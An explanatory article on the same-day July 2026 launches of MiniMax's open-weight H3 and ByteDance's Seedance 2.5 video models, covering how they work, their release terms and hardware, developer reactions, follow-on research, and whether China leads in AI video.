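# The same-day releases of MiniMax H3 and ByteDance Seedance 2.5, and China's lead in AI video

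## The two launches of 31 July 2026 and Bloomberg's claim

On Friday 31 July 2026, two Chinese companies released new AI models that generate video, now usually with sound, from text, images, clips or recordings. MiniMax launched H3, and ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5, the successor to Seedance 2.0, which it released in February. Headlines about an update to "Seedance 2" refer to Seedance 2.5. Advertisers use such models to make commercials, and Chinese studios use them to make micro-dramas, which are serials of very short episodes watched on phones. Bloomberg reported the launches as a sign that Chinese companies, including Kuaishou, lead the United States in a fast-growing market.

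MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up that makes language, music and video models. Its earlier video models were called Hailuo, which is still the name of its consumer app. Baptista, who covered the launch for Reuters, called MiniMax one of China's "AI tigers", a group of well-funded start-ups, and wrote that it was founded in 2022 and went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is far larger than MiniMax. Its Seed research team builds the Seedance models, and its cloud-computing unit, Volcano Engine, sells access to them. The launch of Seedance 2.0 on 9 February drew wide attention from the entertainment industry and set off a rise in Chinese technology shares, according to Caixin's *ByteDance unveils new AI video model sparking rally in Chinese tech stocks* (2026).

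Kuaishou runs a video-sharing platform and competes with ByteDance for the same viewers. It had no part in the two launches of 31 July, but any claim about a Chinese lead also rests on its video model, Kling. Kuaishou launched Kling in June 2024 (China Daily, *Video generation AI creating new niche*, 2025) and released Kling 3.0 a few days before Seedance 2.0 came out.

### How a prompt becomes a clip

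Raw video is too large for a neural network to handle directly. A 15-second clip at 24 frames a second and 1280 by 720 pixels has 360 frames and about 332 million pixels, or roughly a billion numbers at three colour values per pixel. The first component is therefore a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress a clip into a much smaller grid and to rebuild the frames from it with little visible loss. If the VAE reduces height and width eightfold and time fourfold, the grid has 160 by 90 by 90 positions, about 1.3 million, each holding a short list of numbers. The software groups these positions into tokens, the units that the main network processes.

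The main network works by removing noise. In one common version of the training, engineers take the compressed form of a real clip, x, and blend it with random noise, n:

blend = (1 − t) · x + t · n

Here t runs from 0, the clean clip, to 1, pure noise. The network receives the blend, the value of t and a description of the clip, and learns to predict the difference n − x. After many millions of examples, it can estimate the direction from any noisy blend to the clean clip. To make a new clip, the software starts from pure noise at t = 1 and runs the network repeatedly, each time subtracting a small share of the predicted difference, until it reaches a clean compressed clip at t = 0.

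The prompt steers each of these steps. A language component turns the words into numbers that feed into the network alongside the noisy tokens. Reference inputs, such as a photograph of an actor or a recording of a voice, can enter in much the same way. The same prompt with different starting noise produces a different video.

Most current video models use a diffusion transformer. A transformer compares every token with every other, which helps a face in the last second match the face in the first. Doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples the comparisons, so developers put much effort into compression, and a model that makes 30 seconds in one pass where its predecessor made 15 counts as an advance. The choice of network has also mattered commercially. According to KrASIA's *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*, ByteDance started by extending an older image-model design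 to handle time, while Kuaishou's team went straight to the diffusion transformer, the design OpenAI had chosen for Sora. KrASIA reports that the resulting gap kept Kuaishou's Kling model ahead for nearly a year.

Finally, the VAE's decoder expands the cleaned-up grid into frames. A separate model can add sound to the finished video, but H3 and Seedance 2.5 both generate sound and video together. In a joint design, the audio typically has its own compressed tokens, and the network cleans up the audio and video tokens side by side, so that the sound of a slamming door falls on the frame where the door shuts.

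People can use a finished model in three ways. The simplest is an app. Software developers usually want an API, a paid interface through which their own programs send requests to a model running on the maker's servers. With either, the maker can raise the price, refuse a prompt or withdraw the model. With open weights, the maker publishes the trained parameters, and others can download them, run them on their own machines and retrain them on their own footage, subject to the maker's licence. After MiniMax published H3's weights, Willison (2026), a software developer, ran the model on his MacBook Pro. ByteDance keeps Seedance 2.5 closed. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model* compares the two on this point but notes that MiniMax held back some parts of H3.

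### The run-up and the day

On 23 June, ByteDance's cloud unit announced that Seedance 2.5, intended for professional filmmakers and advertisers, was in late-stage testing and would launch in early July, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Targets July Launch of Upgraded AI Video Model* (2026). The model did not launch in early July. That same month, in its early days, Reuters reported, citing a person with direct knowledge, that MiniMax planned to launch H3 later in July.

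Both models were released on 31 July 2026, but neither company gave a time in its launch post. Reuters' *China's MiniMax releases H3 video model* (2026), as republished by the Abu Dhabi paper Aletihad, is timestamped 08:49, which is 12:49 in Beijing if Aletihad used local time. Caixin's *字节跳动、MiniMax同日发布新模型 推AI一键完成视频创作* (2026), a Chinese-language report in the business magazine, covers both launches and is timestamped 14:51 Beijing time. Both models were therefore out by mid-afternoon in China, but the timestamps don't show which came first.

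MiniMax announced H3, a model that makes clips of up to 15 seconds at 2K resolution with stereo sound and can also edit existing footage. In its launch post, MiniMax promised to open the weights "in the coming days" and advertised a price per second at 2K of less than a third of the price of mainstream models. The Hong Kong news agency HKCNA reported in *中國AI初創企業MiniMax發布多模態生成模型H3* (2026) that the company's Hong Kong shares rose by as much as 14% during the day and closed about 12% up.

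ByteDance's announcement, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), describes single clips of up to 30 seconds, more reference material per request, and edits to particular seconds of a video. The company also acknowledged that complex motion and scenes with several interacting subjects still needed work.

On Friday evening, ByteDance was gradually rolling out Seedance 2.5 to users of Jimeng AI, its image and video app, and of the Pro version of its chatbot Doubao. Developers could not yet build on the model because the API was still to come, according to TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seedance 2.5 video generation model* (2026). MiniMax was quoting prices for H3, but nobody outside the company could download it. That evening the technology site IT之家 (ITHome) found the download date on ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models. IT之家's *MiniMax H3 通用多模态视频模型将于 8 月 3 日开源，最高可支持 15s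 2K 分辨率* (2026) gave it as midnight Beijing time on 3 August.

Outsiders could use both models almost immediately. Huxiu's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026), published by 12:14 on Saturday, compared them using the same prompts and reference material. Its testers used Seedance 2.5 through a creation tool called Xiaoyunque, which offered them 720p output, and they warned readers not to attribute every difference in sharpness to the underlying models. H3's weights followed on 3 August. The same day, van Weelie's *MiniMax releases MiniMax H3* (2026) described the model as live in MiniMax's API and the Hailuo app.

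The models released that Friday may soon be outdated. ByteDance reportedly plans to release Seedance 3.0 in late December, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026).

### Coincidence or timing?

Some evidence suggests that the two rivals' same-day launches were planned. ByteDance was weeks behind its own target and could have known from Reuters that H3 was due before the end of July. It then launched Seedance 2.5 without an API. MiniMax launched H3 three days before the weights were available, although openness was a large part of its pitch. A company might launch this way to draw attention from a competitor's release, or to keep a competitor from doing the same to its own.

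The timing and the app-first release may also have ordinary explanations. Software is often delayed, and a product that misses early July often comes out at the end of the month. Reuters reported in early July that MiniMax already planned to launch H3 later that month, so a date at the end of July needs no special explanation. Companies commonly launch in apps first and add an API later. When many companies release models every few weeks, some of the dates will coincide. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known for its language models, released a public test version of an API for its V4-Flash model on the same Friday.

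Neither launch post mentions the other company or explains the date, and press coverage of the day does not establish whether the timing was coordinated. Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, told the Global Times that the cluster of releases was "no coincidence", but Hu was referring to years of accumulated progress in Chinese AI and did not suggest that anyone had coordinated the dates. If ByteDance had not missed its target date, the launches would have fallen weeks apart, and there would have been no same-day release to read as a sign of national strength.

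### Four ways of telling the same Friday

Bloomberg framed the story as a contest between China and the United States. The Financial Times' *Chinese AI groups pull ahead of US rivals in video generation race* had made the same case before either model was released. Its evidence included the experience of one customer, Ben Chiang of the start-up Director AI, which produces cartoons and short dramas. Chiang said that most of the American models the company had tried were "not very good at video generation", and blamed stricter content controls for some of the difference. Director AI mainly used Kling and switched to Seedance 2.0 or Hailuo depending on the job and the cost.

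Reuters described the competition differently. It wrote of a fast-growing market "led by rivals ByteDance and Kuaishou", both Chinese companies, but did not say how far ahead of any American company they were. Its story did not mention Seedance 2.5 and focused on MiniMax's open weights and H3's compatibility with Chinese-made chips, at a time when China's AI companies want to depend less on American semiconductors.

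Caixin's *ByteDance, MiniMax Roll Out Upgraded AI-Video Models* (2026) describes Chinese developers competing with one another for micro-drama producers and advertisers, and for the business that became available in China when OpenAI suspended its Sora 2 model. This complicates Bloomberg's claim, because if part of the Chinese companies' position comes from an American company's departure, their market share is weaker evidence of their models' quality than it seems. However, Caixin's Chinese-language report also credits Seedance 2.0 with a larger lead in quality over its competitors than any other video model had in the first half of the year.

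The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, gave the broadest account. In *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*, Liu (2026) presented the video models and DeepSeek's release as proof of a national run of breakthroughs, and also discussed American threats of sanctions over the alleged copying of US models. Liu reported that Chinese models account for 41% of open-source downloads worldwide, and that the five most-used models in July on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, were all Chinese. Neither figure shows who leads in video, because the download figure covers open models of every kind and the OpenRouter list includes no video generators.

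### What it would take to show a lead

"China leads" could refer to the quality of the clips, revenue or how widely the models are available. A company might make the best-looking clips and earn little from them, or earn a great deal from a model that most of the world cannot use. The claim also depends on whether it compares the best Chinese model with the best American one or counts the Chinese companies near the top, since China could have three strong firms without having the best model.

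A lead in AI video most naturally means better output. In the usual test, people see two clips made from the same prompt, without the makers' names, and choose the better one. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes a ranking of models based on such votes. Leading such a ranking would be good but limited evidence of better output. Models may rank differently for generating clips from text, animating still images and editing existing footage, and a viewer who prefers the prettier clip may not know that it leaves out half of what the director asked for.

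A lead in revenue is harder to establish, because some companies disclose much more than others. Kuaishou has disclosed sales for Kling, including more than $20 million in December 2025. ByteDance is not publicly listed and has no duty to publish figures for Seedance. A fair comparison would also have to define the market. It would plainly include subscriptions and API fees, but probably not the advertising that runs alongside AI-made dramas, though that may be worth more.

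Launch dates can show whether releases are getting faster, but only if there is agreement on what counts as a launch. ByteDance launched early versions of Seedance in June and December 2025, then 2.0 in February 2026 and 2.5 in July. But Seedance 2.5 has at least three possible launch dates: the announcement in June, the app release on 31 July and the later API release. Version numbers are also a marketing decision, so a long list of them shows how often a company releases models but not how much each model improved.

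Wider availability depends on who can use a model, in which countries, at what price and with what freedom to alter it. An open-weight model with a restrictive licence may reach fewer businesses than a closed one with a cheap API. Foreign use is one measure of availability. ByteDance told Caixin that the share of Seedance 2.0 requests coming from outside China had grown from a third to a half by the end of June.

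## MiniMax H3: how it works and what was released

H3 is a chain of three systems. H3-Context-IR rewrites the user's request as a long, structured description. H3-Base turns that description into a clip with stereo sound at 768p (768 pixels on the shorter side). H3-Regenerate-2K then makes a 2K version of the clip. On 3 August MiniMax published the weights of H3-Base and kept the other two systems on its own servers, so people who downloaded H3 got only one of the three systems that MiniMax's paying customers use.

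### One request through the three stages

In the model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights, MiniMax gives an example of editing existing footage. The user supplies a video of a young man in a pink suit holding a black lamb in a pasture while music plays, and a separate recording of a calm male voice. The model should produce a five-second video in which the man speaks two lines of dialogue in that voice.

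H3-Context-IR ("IR" stands for "intermediate representation") first works out what each file is for, identifying the man as the subject, the video as the footage to edit, the soundtrack as background music and the recording as the pattern for the voice. It then specifies that the man, his clothes, the lamb and the framing should stay the same, and that part of the music should be kept. Next, it describes the shot, including the dialogue, its language, the camera movement and the moment when the man's lips close. It may also add details that the user left out. This request used about 33,000 language-model tokens of input and 6,000 of output. MiniMax calls this stage critical to the quality of the result.

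H3-Base receives the description along with the files and generates the picture and sound, at 24 frames a second.

The last stage, H3-Regenerate-2K, runs the H3 model again with the 768p clip, the description and the user's reference files as input, and generates a new clip at 2K. An ordinary upscaler is usually a separate network that receives only the low-resolution frames. If a shop sign in those frames is a smear a few pixels high, they don't contain enough detail to recover the letters. H3 can copy the letters from a reference image that shows the sign clearly. MiniMax names small text and fine detail as the main gains. The drawback is the compute needed to run a large model a second time at a much higher resolution. Because the model generates the frames again, the 2K clip may also differ in small ways from the 768p draft.

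H3 accepts files in two modes. In first-and-last-frame mode, the user writes a prompt and can add one or two images to set the opening frame, the closing frame or both. In reference mode, the user can supply up to nine images, three videos and three sound recordings, but no more than 12 files in all. Each video or recording must last 2 to 15 seconds, and the combined length is limited to 15 seconds for videos and another 15 for recordings. A recording cannot be the only reference. The output lasts 4 to 15 seconds. MiniMax says dialogue is stable in 11 languages, including Chinese, English, Arabic and Spanish.

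### Inside H3-Base

H3 interprets the description mostly with its text encoder, Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba that handles both language and images. The video model receives the numbers from Qwen's 50th layer, which represent the meaning of the text and pictures, rather than Qwen's written answers. Reference images and videos also go through H3's own visual compressor, which preserves their appearance in much more detail. Sound goes only through an audio compressor.

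All of this enters one transformer with 33 billion parameters. The transformer is "dense", meaning that it does not switch parts on and off for different tokens, and "single-stream", meaning that text, picture and sound tokens travel in one sequence through the same main layers. Some designs give each kind of data its own branch, but H3 keeps separate parameters for each kind only at the input and output and in AdaLN (adaptive layer normalisation).

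AdaLN rescales and shifts the values that pass through each block of the network, by amounts that depend on the noise level and the type of token. It holds about 13 billion of the model's 33 billion parameters. A program that only generates clips can calculate the scaling and shift amounts in advance and store them, so it needs only the other 20 billion or so parameters in memory. Sawfwair's *MiniMax-H3 FL2VA MLX compact BF16*, a version for Apple computers, has 20.11 billion.

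The published weights also include a shortcut. Video models commonly run the network twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerate the difference so that the clip follows the prompt more closely:

guided prediction = without + s · (with − without)

Here s sets the strength of the effect. MiniMax trained H3 to produce the guided prediction in a single run, a process called guidance distillation. This roughly halves the computation at each step, but it later caused problems for people who wanted to retrain the model.

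### What changed from Hailuo 02

For H3, MiniMax dropped the architecture of Hailuo 02, one of its earlier video models. MiniMax wrote in the launch post that this architecture had given it significant advantages but would needlessly complicate a model meant for many tasks. Video systems had tended to use separate models for animating a photograph, copying a movement, imitating a voice or editing a clip. MiniMax trained H3 on all of these tasks together from the start, along with generating images, video and audio from text alone. It also stopped treating speech, sound effects and music as separate kinds of audio.

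An ordinary caption describes only the target video, such as a man singing on a staircase. For this kind of training, H3's captions must also describe how the reference material relates to the target, for example that the camera movement comes from the first video, the singer's appearance from the second image and the vocals from the third file. Because the captions describe these relationships in ordinary language, a user can ask for combinations that no engineer has defined as a task. MiniMax built dedicated models to write the captions. Most source material took around 100,000 tokens of analysis, which the system condensed to an average of about 4,000.

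This explains why Context-IR matters so much. H3-Base learned from long captions full of such relationships, and a one-line prompt looks nothing like them.

According to the launch post, other changes made H3 cheaper. A new compressor shortens the sequences fourfold, and a training set-up that handles understanding and generation separately raised throughput by nearly 30%. The post includes no experiment isolating each change's effect on quality, so it is hard to tell whether H3 improved because of its general-purpose design, its captions or better data.

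### Why 2K depends on compression

The model card gives the compression factors, and they are enough to estimate the size of a job. H3's visual VAE compresses video 4-fold in time and 16-fold in each spatial direction. H3 then groups the result into squares of two by two, so that each token covers 32 by 32 pixels over four frames. The 360 frames of a 15-second clip become 90 compressed, or "latent", frames:

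- At 1344×768: 42 × 24 × 90 = 90,720 tokens
- At 2560×1440: 80 × 45 × 90 = 324,000 tokens

These figures are approximate because the software rounds a 15-second request to 362 frames. The 2K clip has about 3.6 times as many tokens as the 768p clip. The transformer's comparisons grow with the square of the number of tokens, so the 2K clip requires almost 13 times as many comparisons.

With a more conventional VAE that shrinks each side 8-fold and the same two-by-two grouping, each token would cover 16 by 16 pixels. The 2K clip would then need 1,296,000 tokens, four times as many as in H3, and 16 times as many comparisons. MiniMax reports the same fourfold saving over its earlier compressor but does not say which factors that compressor used.

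Heavy compression loses detail. Each H3 token represents 12,288 colour values (32 × 32 pixels, four frames, three colours) with 96 numbers, a reduction of 128 to 1, and the decoder has to reconstruct the rest. MiniMax trained an additional decoder after finishing the encoder, partly to improve that reconstruction, and lists visual detail among the things to improve in future versions.

Sound adds very little to the model's workload. The audio compressor produces 40 positions a second for each stereo channel, or 1,200 for a 15-second clip, which is just over 1% of the number of video tokens at 768p.

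References can greatly increase the number of tokens H3 has to process. A 15-second reference video adds about as many tokens as a generated clip of the same length and resolution. vLLM's *MiniMaxAI/MiniMax-H3*, a set-up guide from an open-source project for running AI models, gives an idea of the effect on generation time. On four Nvidia B300 data-centre chips, an 8.7-second clip in first-and-last-frame mode took 87 seconds to generate. A 15-second clip with two reference videos took about 784 seconds on the same hardware, nine times as long for a clip less than twice the length.

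The 2K pass requires both kinds of extra computation, since the 768p draft is itself a reference. If the draft is compressed as usual, the model has to process about 415,000 tokens, not counting the user's own files. In the final stage of training, MiniMax introduced sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others. The first public release used full attention, and MiniMax said it would publish the sparse version later.

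### What people could download

The 3 August release contained two versions of H3-Base, one for each input mode, called FL2VA (first and last frame to video and audio) and Ref2VA (reference to video and audio). Each comes with a transformer, the Qwen text encoder, both compressors and the files needed to prepare text for the model. With these, a developer can generate 768p clips with sound and retrain the model.

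The release did not include Context-IR, which MiniMax said relies on several models and services that run on its servers. The company instead offered an API for it, along with guides for developers who want to write the descriptions themselves or build a substitute. Regenerate-2K was also left out, but MiniMax promised to release it when it was ready. MiniMax therefore tells users who want 2K output to send their request to the company for a description, generate the clip on their own machine, and send it back to the company for the final pass.

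Little seems to have changed since. In late November, MiniMax's deployment guide (MiniMax, 2026) still described both systems as absent from the open release, although its stated last review date was 26 August. In *Minimax H3 2K Upscaler?*, a discussion started by AlperKTS on the model's Hugging Face page, a user asked about the 2K system. The reply, apparently from MiniMax, was that the company would open it once the technology became stable.

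H3 is still far more open than Seedance 2.5. But MiniMax's API runs a larger system than the one available for download, so clips from the API are not a reliable way to judge the open model. The licence also excludes several large markets, including the United States, unless the user obtains separate permission.

### Hardware and Chinese chips

Running H3 in its original form takes a lot of memory. One version occupies 135 GiB on disk, and the text encoder accounts for almost half of that. In its guide, MiniMax uses eight Nvidia B200 chips as the reference set-up but stresses that this is not a minimum. The model card includes a command for four chips but does not specify the type.

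Enthusiasts can run H3 on less powerful hardware. vLLM describes a set-up with two Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming cards, which keeps most of the model in main memory and moves pieces to the cards as needed. It needs roughly 384 GB of main memory, far more than a normal desktop has, and starts at a reduced resolution of 1024×576. Another option is ComfyUI, a program in which users build image and video workflows by connecting boxes. It added support for H3 on release day, according to the MiniMax H3 page on ComfyUI Wiki, a community site. Its ready-made workflows use smaller files that leave out the AdaLN parameters and store the rest less precisely. MiniMax warns that their quality can differ from the original's.

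vLLM's timings show how much speed depends on hardware and on later modifications to the model. All of these clips are 768 pixels high:

| Hardware | Model | Length of clip | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AMD MI300X | Original H3 | 8.7 seconds | 267 seconds |
| Four Nvidia B300 | Original H3 | 8.7 seconds | 87 seconds |
| Eight Nvidia B300 | Original H3 | 15 seconds | 113 seconds |
| Eight Nvidia B300 | H3 with Turbo add-on | 15 seconds | 16.5 seconds |
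| Eight Nvidia B300 | FastH3 | 15 seconds | 10.8 seconds |

The rows are not a strict comparison of the chips, because some requests included starting images and others were text only. In the last row, FastH3, a modified version of the model, generates a clip in less time than it takes to watch it.

The evidence on Chinese chips is thinner. MiniMax said at launch that it had considered hardware compatibility from the earliest stages of H3's design. vLLM gives working instructions for running H3 on a single Ascend 950PR, a Huawei chip, using a version of the model with its numbers rounded to save memory. It gives no generation times for that chip, so its speed can't be compared with that of Nvidia's or AMD's chips. In its own guide, MiniMax advises readers not to treat Ascend set-ups as verified until it publishes test results. H3 can run on a Chinese chip, but it is not yet clear whether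 the chip runs it quickly or cheaply enough to replace Nvidia's.

### Complaints from developers

The angriest criticism came in *Where is the money, Lebowski?*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page. A user there called H3 a 500 GB "Frankenstein" held together with duct tape and objected that MiniMax had borrowed the text encoder from Alibaba, published two copies of the same transformer and exaggerated the audio quality. MiniMax has not replied in the thread. Another participant, a 3D animator, answered that the clips were very good and followed prompts well.

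The charge of duplication is largely right. ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Hybrid Merge* (2026) reports a number-by-number comparison of the two transformers, which found that most of their weights were identical or extremely close and that the important differences were in the AdaLN parameters. But only Ref2VA can use reference files, and its raw picture and sound are noticeably worse than FL2VA's. To test how far one model could do both jobs, a community developer took FL2VA and replaced the AdaLN weights in its later blocks with those from Ref2VA, without further training. Replacing more blocks makes the model follow references better but slightly lowers quality. Even so, the merge suggests that MiniMax could have made the release smaller.

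Much of the 500 GB comes from how the files are packaged. Two versions at 135 GiB each come to 270 GiB, and each contains its own copy of the same text encoder. Hugging Face then added the weights in a second file format. In *Scope the download command to the original checkpoint folders*, multimodalart, a Hugging Face staff member, explained that the basic download command now fetched both formats, roughly double the data, and changed the instructions so that users could choose one.

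The complaint about the encoder is accurate but is a weaker criticism. H3 does depend on Alibaba's open model to interpret prompts, and MiniMax says it wants to bring in abilities from its own M-series language models in the next generation. But the encoder doesn't generate any frames or sound, and open weights are meant to let other companies build on a model. The user correctly calculated that H3 reduces 32,000 audio samples a second to 40 positions, a factor of 800. However, each position holds a list of numbers, and a trained decoder rebuilds the sound from them, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to how the result sounds.

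A more practical complaint is that H3 is hard to retrain. MiniMax had presented open weights as a way for people to build their own versions, but it published only the guidance-distilled weights. In *Any plans to release a non-distilled base model for training?*, another Hugging Face discussion, users reported weak or broken results when they tried to teach H3 new concepts. One explained that the usual measure of training error can fall while the model gradually gets worse at following prompts or changes the speed of movement. Users asked MiniMax for the original weights or, failing that, the equations it had used in the distillation. The discussion contains no reply from the company. Retraining is possible, and MiniMax's guide points to an outside recipe, but the company has not verified it.

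The user post *Thanks and Suggestions* called H3 much better than LTX, a competing open video model, but noticeably slower. It said that 10 to 15 seconds was too short for many purposes and that joining clips end to end left visible seams. It also asked for a version of H3 that edits still images.

### What others built on H3

Developers first worked on speed. H3 normally takes about 50 steps to turn noise into a clip. ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Turbo LoRA v1.0* (2026) reports that by 11 August a group called LightX2V had published add-ons that reduce this to eight or four. These add-ons are LoRAs, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves without replacing it. MiniMax cautions in its guide that the eight-step add-on can reduce the quality of motion and sound. The FastH3 models, from a project called FastVideo, also work in four or eight steps.

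Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), almost all of whom work at ByteDance, worked on the same problem using their competitor's model. In *PDMD*, they trained a "student" version of H3 to make clips in four steps. They started from a standard method in which the original H3 acts as a fixed teacher and a third network, the critic, learns what the student's clips currently look like. The training program adds noise to one of the student's clips, and the teacher and the critic each estimate how to remove it. The difference between their estimates, d, shows how the student should change.

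The trouble is that the critic is always somewhat out of date, and its errors accumulate in the student. With the standard method, H3's colours became visibly oversaturated after 500 rounds of training. The researchers' remedy uses r, the gap between the critic's cleaned-up clip and the student's clip, which on average equals the critic's error. They remove the part of d that points in the same direction as r:

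d′ = d − (d·r / r·r) r

This takes one line of code. On 387 test prompts, the resulting model scored 83.17 for visual quality, 0.41 points above the best competing fast version, and beat the other four-step models on all six audio measures. The visual margin is small, but people who compared the clips also preferred the new method for picture, motion and sound.

*On-Policy Codec Distillation for Efficient All-in-One Video Generation* (Wang, Blackburn-Matzen and colleagues, 2026), from Adobe and the University of Virginia, describes a way to process reference files with less computation. A reference video often repeats the same background in every frame, and ordinary video compression already detects this repetition. For each block of a frame, it records how the block has moved since an earlier frame and what is new. The researchers used those records to discard reference tokens that show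 little movement and nothing new. They then trained an add-on so that the model's output from the remaining tokens matched the original model's output from all of them. H3's denoising ran up to 3.7 times as fast at similar quality.

Neither project would have been possible through an API, because both required access to the model's internal predictions. Researchers have also studied H3 itself, for example in *Can MiniMax-H3 Reason About the Physical World?* (2026). Developers still have to fill gaps in the tools. vLLM's software cannot yet handle the full range of references that H3 accepts. It takes either one image with one recording, or one or more videos without a separate recording.

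MiniMax itself built the still-image version, H3-Image, which generates and edits pictures. It released the model and its weights on 10 November. According to *MiniMax H3-Image 开源，10秒内生成4K图像* (2026), a company announcement carried by the Chinese business site Caijing, H3-Image removes H3's audio branch and keeps the Qwen text encoder. It has 33.1 billion parameters in 50 layers and accepts up to 16 reference images, compared with nine for H3.

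MiniMax says that H3-Image can generate a 4096 by 4096 pixel image in under ten seconds. Zhang (2026), in *实测 MiniMax H3 Image*, a hands-on test for the technology site ifanr, measured 10 to 20 seconds. That is still fast for an image with more than four times as many pixels as a 2K video frame. If H3-Image compresses images as heavily as H3 compresses video, an image of this size is about 16,000 tokens, less than a fifth as many as a 15-second clip at 768p.

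The chip support was also broader than what vLLM documents for H3. *MiniMax H3-Image开源，10秒内生成4K图像* (Luo, 2026) reported that MiniMax had worked on first-day compatibility with Huawei's Ascend and seven other Chinese chip brands, including Moore Threads, Biren and Hygon, as well as with Nvidia, AMD and Intel.

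## ByteDance's Seedance 2.5: longer clips and finer editing

ByteDance has published much less about Seedance 2.5 than MiniMax has about H3. The launch post for 2.5 describes what the model can do without explaining the network behind it. But ByteDance says 2.5 builds on the architecture of Seedance 2.0, so the documents on 2.0 are the best guide to how 2.5 works and where it is likely to fail.

### Seedance 2.0

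ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) describes a single system that generates picture and sound jointly and accepts text, images, audio and video. ByteDance's earlier work produced picture and sound as parallel, synchronised streams, according to DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Users of 2.0 could supply up to nine images, three videos and three audio recordings and generate a clip of 4 to 15 seconds. MiniMax later set the same limits for H3.

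The model went viral immediately. *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), reports that a week after the release, users were still queuing for more than ten hours a day. It also says that nearly everyone in the micro-drama business was using Seedance 2.0, and mentions a rumour that this was ByteDance's first AI product to make real money. Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, denied that revenue was so high. Caixin attributes the micro-drama industry's rapid adoption to predictable costs and results. Hollywood studios accused ByteDance of infringing their copyrights.

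After the launch, ByteDance published a technical report, *Seedance 2.0*, by De Chen, Liyang Chen and colleagues (2026). *Seedance 2.0* is nearly all evaluation. It covers the input limits, the design of ByteDance's own test, scores for dozens of kinds of prompt, and a list of faults. It doesn't describe the architecture, the number of parameters, the training data or the training methods. ByteDance's launch announcement called the architecture "sparse", as DeepLearning.AI notes, but this could mean either that the network uses only some of its parameters for each token or that it uses sparse attention.

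Seedance 2.0 came first overall in each of the three main tasks in this test. ByteDance designed the test and organised the grading, so those wins deserve some caution. The low marks are more informative, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its own model's faults. Several low marks were in areas that ByteDance set out to improve in 2.5.

### Why 30 seconds is hard

Seedance 2.5 doubles the longest single clip from 15 seconds to 30, a standard length for a television commercial. It also helps drama producers, who can make a two-minute episode from four clips instead of eight, reducing the joins between clips from seven to three. According to 凤凰网, a character's face can change slightly at a join, warm light can turn cold, or a handheld camera can suddenly become a fixed one. Fixing these problems often takes longer than generating the clips.

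Longer clips are harder to generate partly because they require more computation. Doubling a clip's length doubles its tokens and quadruples the comparisons between them, so one 30-second clip needs about twice as many comparisons as two 15-second clips. All of the tokens also have to fit in memory at once. ByteDance has not explained how it kept these demands down, though sparse attention would be one way.

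Training material is another problem. Films and television programmes usually cut every few seconds, so long unbroken shots are scarce.

Longer takes are also more likely to contain errors. Suppose, for illustration, that each second of video has a 5% chance of containing a flaw bad enough to spoil the clip. About 46% of 15-second clips would then be usable, but only 21% of 30-second clips. To get one good 30-second take, a producer would have to generate about 140 seconds of video on average. Getting two good 15-second halves would require only about 65 seconds, because a flaw in one half doesn't spoil the other. One-take generation is therefore worthwhile only if flaws are rare or the producer can repair them without starting again.

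### One scene made two ways

One of ByteDance's demonstrations shows where continuity can break when clips are joined. A singer adjusts her earpiece in a dressing room, turns to the camera and starts to sing. She walks down a dim corridor with her dancers, takes a microphone from a staff member and steps onto a stage. The camera follows her throughout, then pulls back to show the whole arena.

Suppose a producer makes this scene from two 15-second clips, with the cut in the corridor just after she takes the microphone. There are three obvious ways to make the second clip.

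The producer could write a new prompt and supply the same photograph of the singer. Her face should be close to the original, but the model has to invent everything the photograph doesn't show. The earpiece may disappear, the microphone may switch hands, and the dancers may be different people. The song may also resume at a different tempo or in a different key.

Using the last frame of the first clip as the first frame of the second keeps everything in view looking the same where the clips join. But a still frame contains no movement, so the singer may change pace and the camera may lurch. The frame also contains no sound, and it doesn't show the singer's face if she has her back to the camera.

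The third way is to supply the whole first clip and ask the model to extend it, which preserves the movement and the song. This was Seedance 2.0's weakest reference task. Chen and colleagues gave the model 1.93 out of 3 for following instructions when extending a video, and 32% of its attempts earned full marks. Google's Veo 3.1 scored 2.78, with full marks on 89% of attempts, although it could extend only its own videos. Seedance 2.0 scored 2.88 on the related task of continuing a story in new shots, though colours shifted and characters went missing or appeared twice.

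When the model makes all 30 seconds in one pass, it doesn't have to match two clips where they join. The network removes noise from the whole scene at once, so the singer's face in the dressing room can shape her face on the stage, even if she turns away in between. The ending can also influence the beginning. In the two-clip version, the model makes the first half without information about the second, so it may spend too long on the corridor and leave too little time for the concert.

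A single pass doesn't guarantee continuity, since a face can still drift and two dancers can still merge. Joined clips are less of a handicap if the director wants a cut anyway, because the audience expects the framing and light to change when the picture jumps from the corridor to a wide shot of the arena. A single pass helps most in an unbroken shot like this one, or where a song or conversation runs across the cut.

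Videos longer than 30 seconds still have joins between segments. ByteDance says users can extend a clip in several rounds to make a video lasting minutes, with the characters, setting and pacing staying consistent. The launch post includes an example in which a boy with a football runs off a train and a man chases him, but no score to compare with the 1.93 for Seedance 2.0.

### Fifty references

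Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio recordings as references in one request. Advertisers need the product in a video to match the one on sale from every angle, and drama producers need the same actors, costumes and rooms in episode 40 as in episode 1. With only nine images, a scene with four characters would have about two for each character and one for the set.

The prompt in ByteDance's concert example uses 18 images, twice as many as Seedance 2.0 allowed: one for the hall, four for the singer and leading musicians, five for the rest of the orchestra, four for the choir and four for the audience.

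Extra references give more control only if the model applies each one to the right thing. Seedance 2.0 struggled to give a particular face a particular voice, a basic need for drama producers. When Chen and colleagues supplied a picture of a person and a recording, the model scored 2.29 out of 3 for following the task and 2.37 out of 5 for matching the references. The only other model that could attempt this, Kling 3 Omni, did slightly worse.

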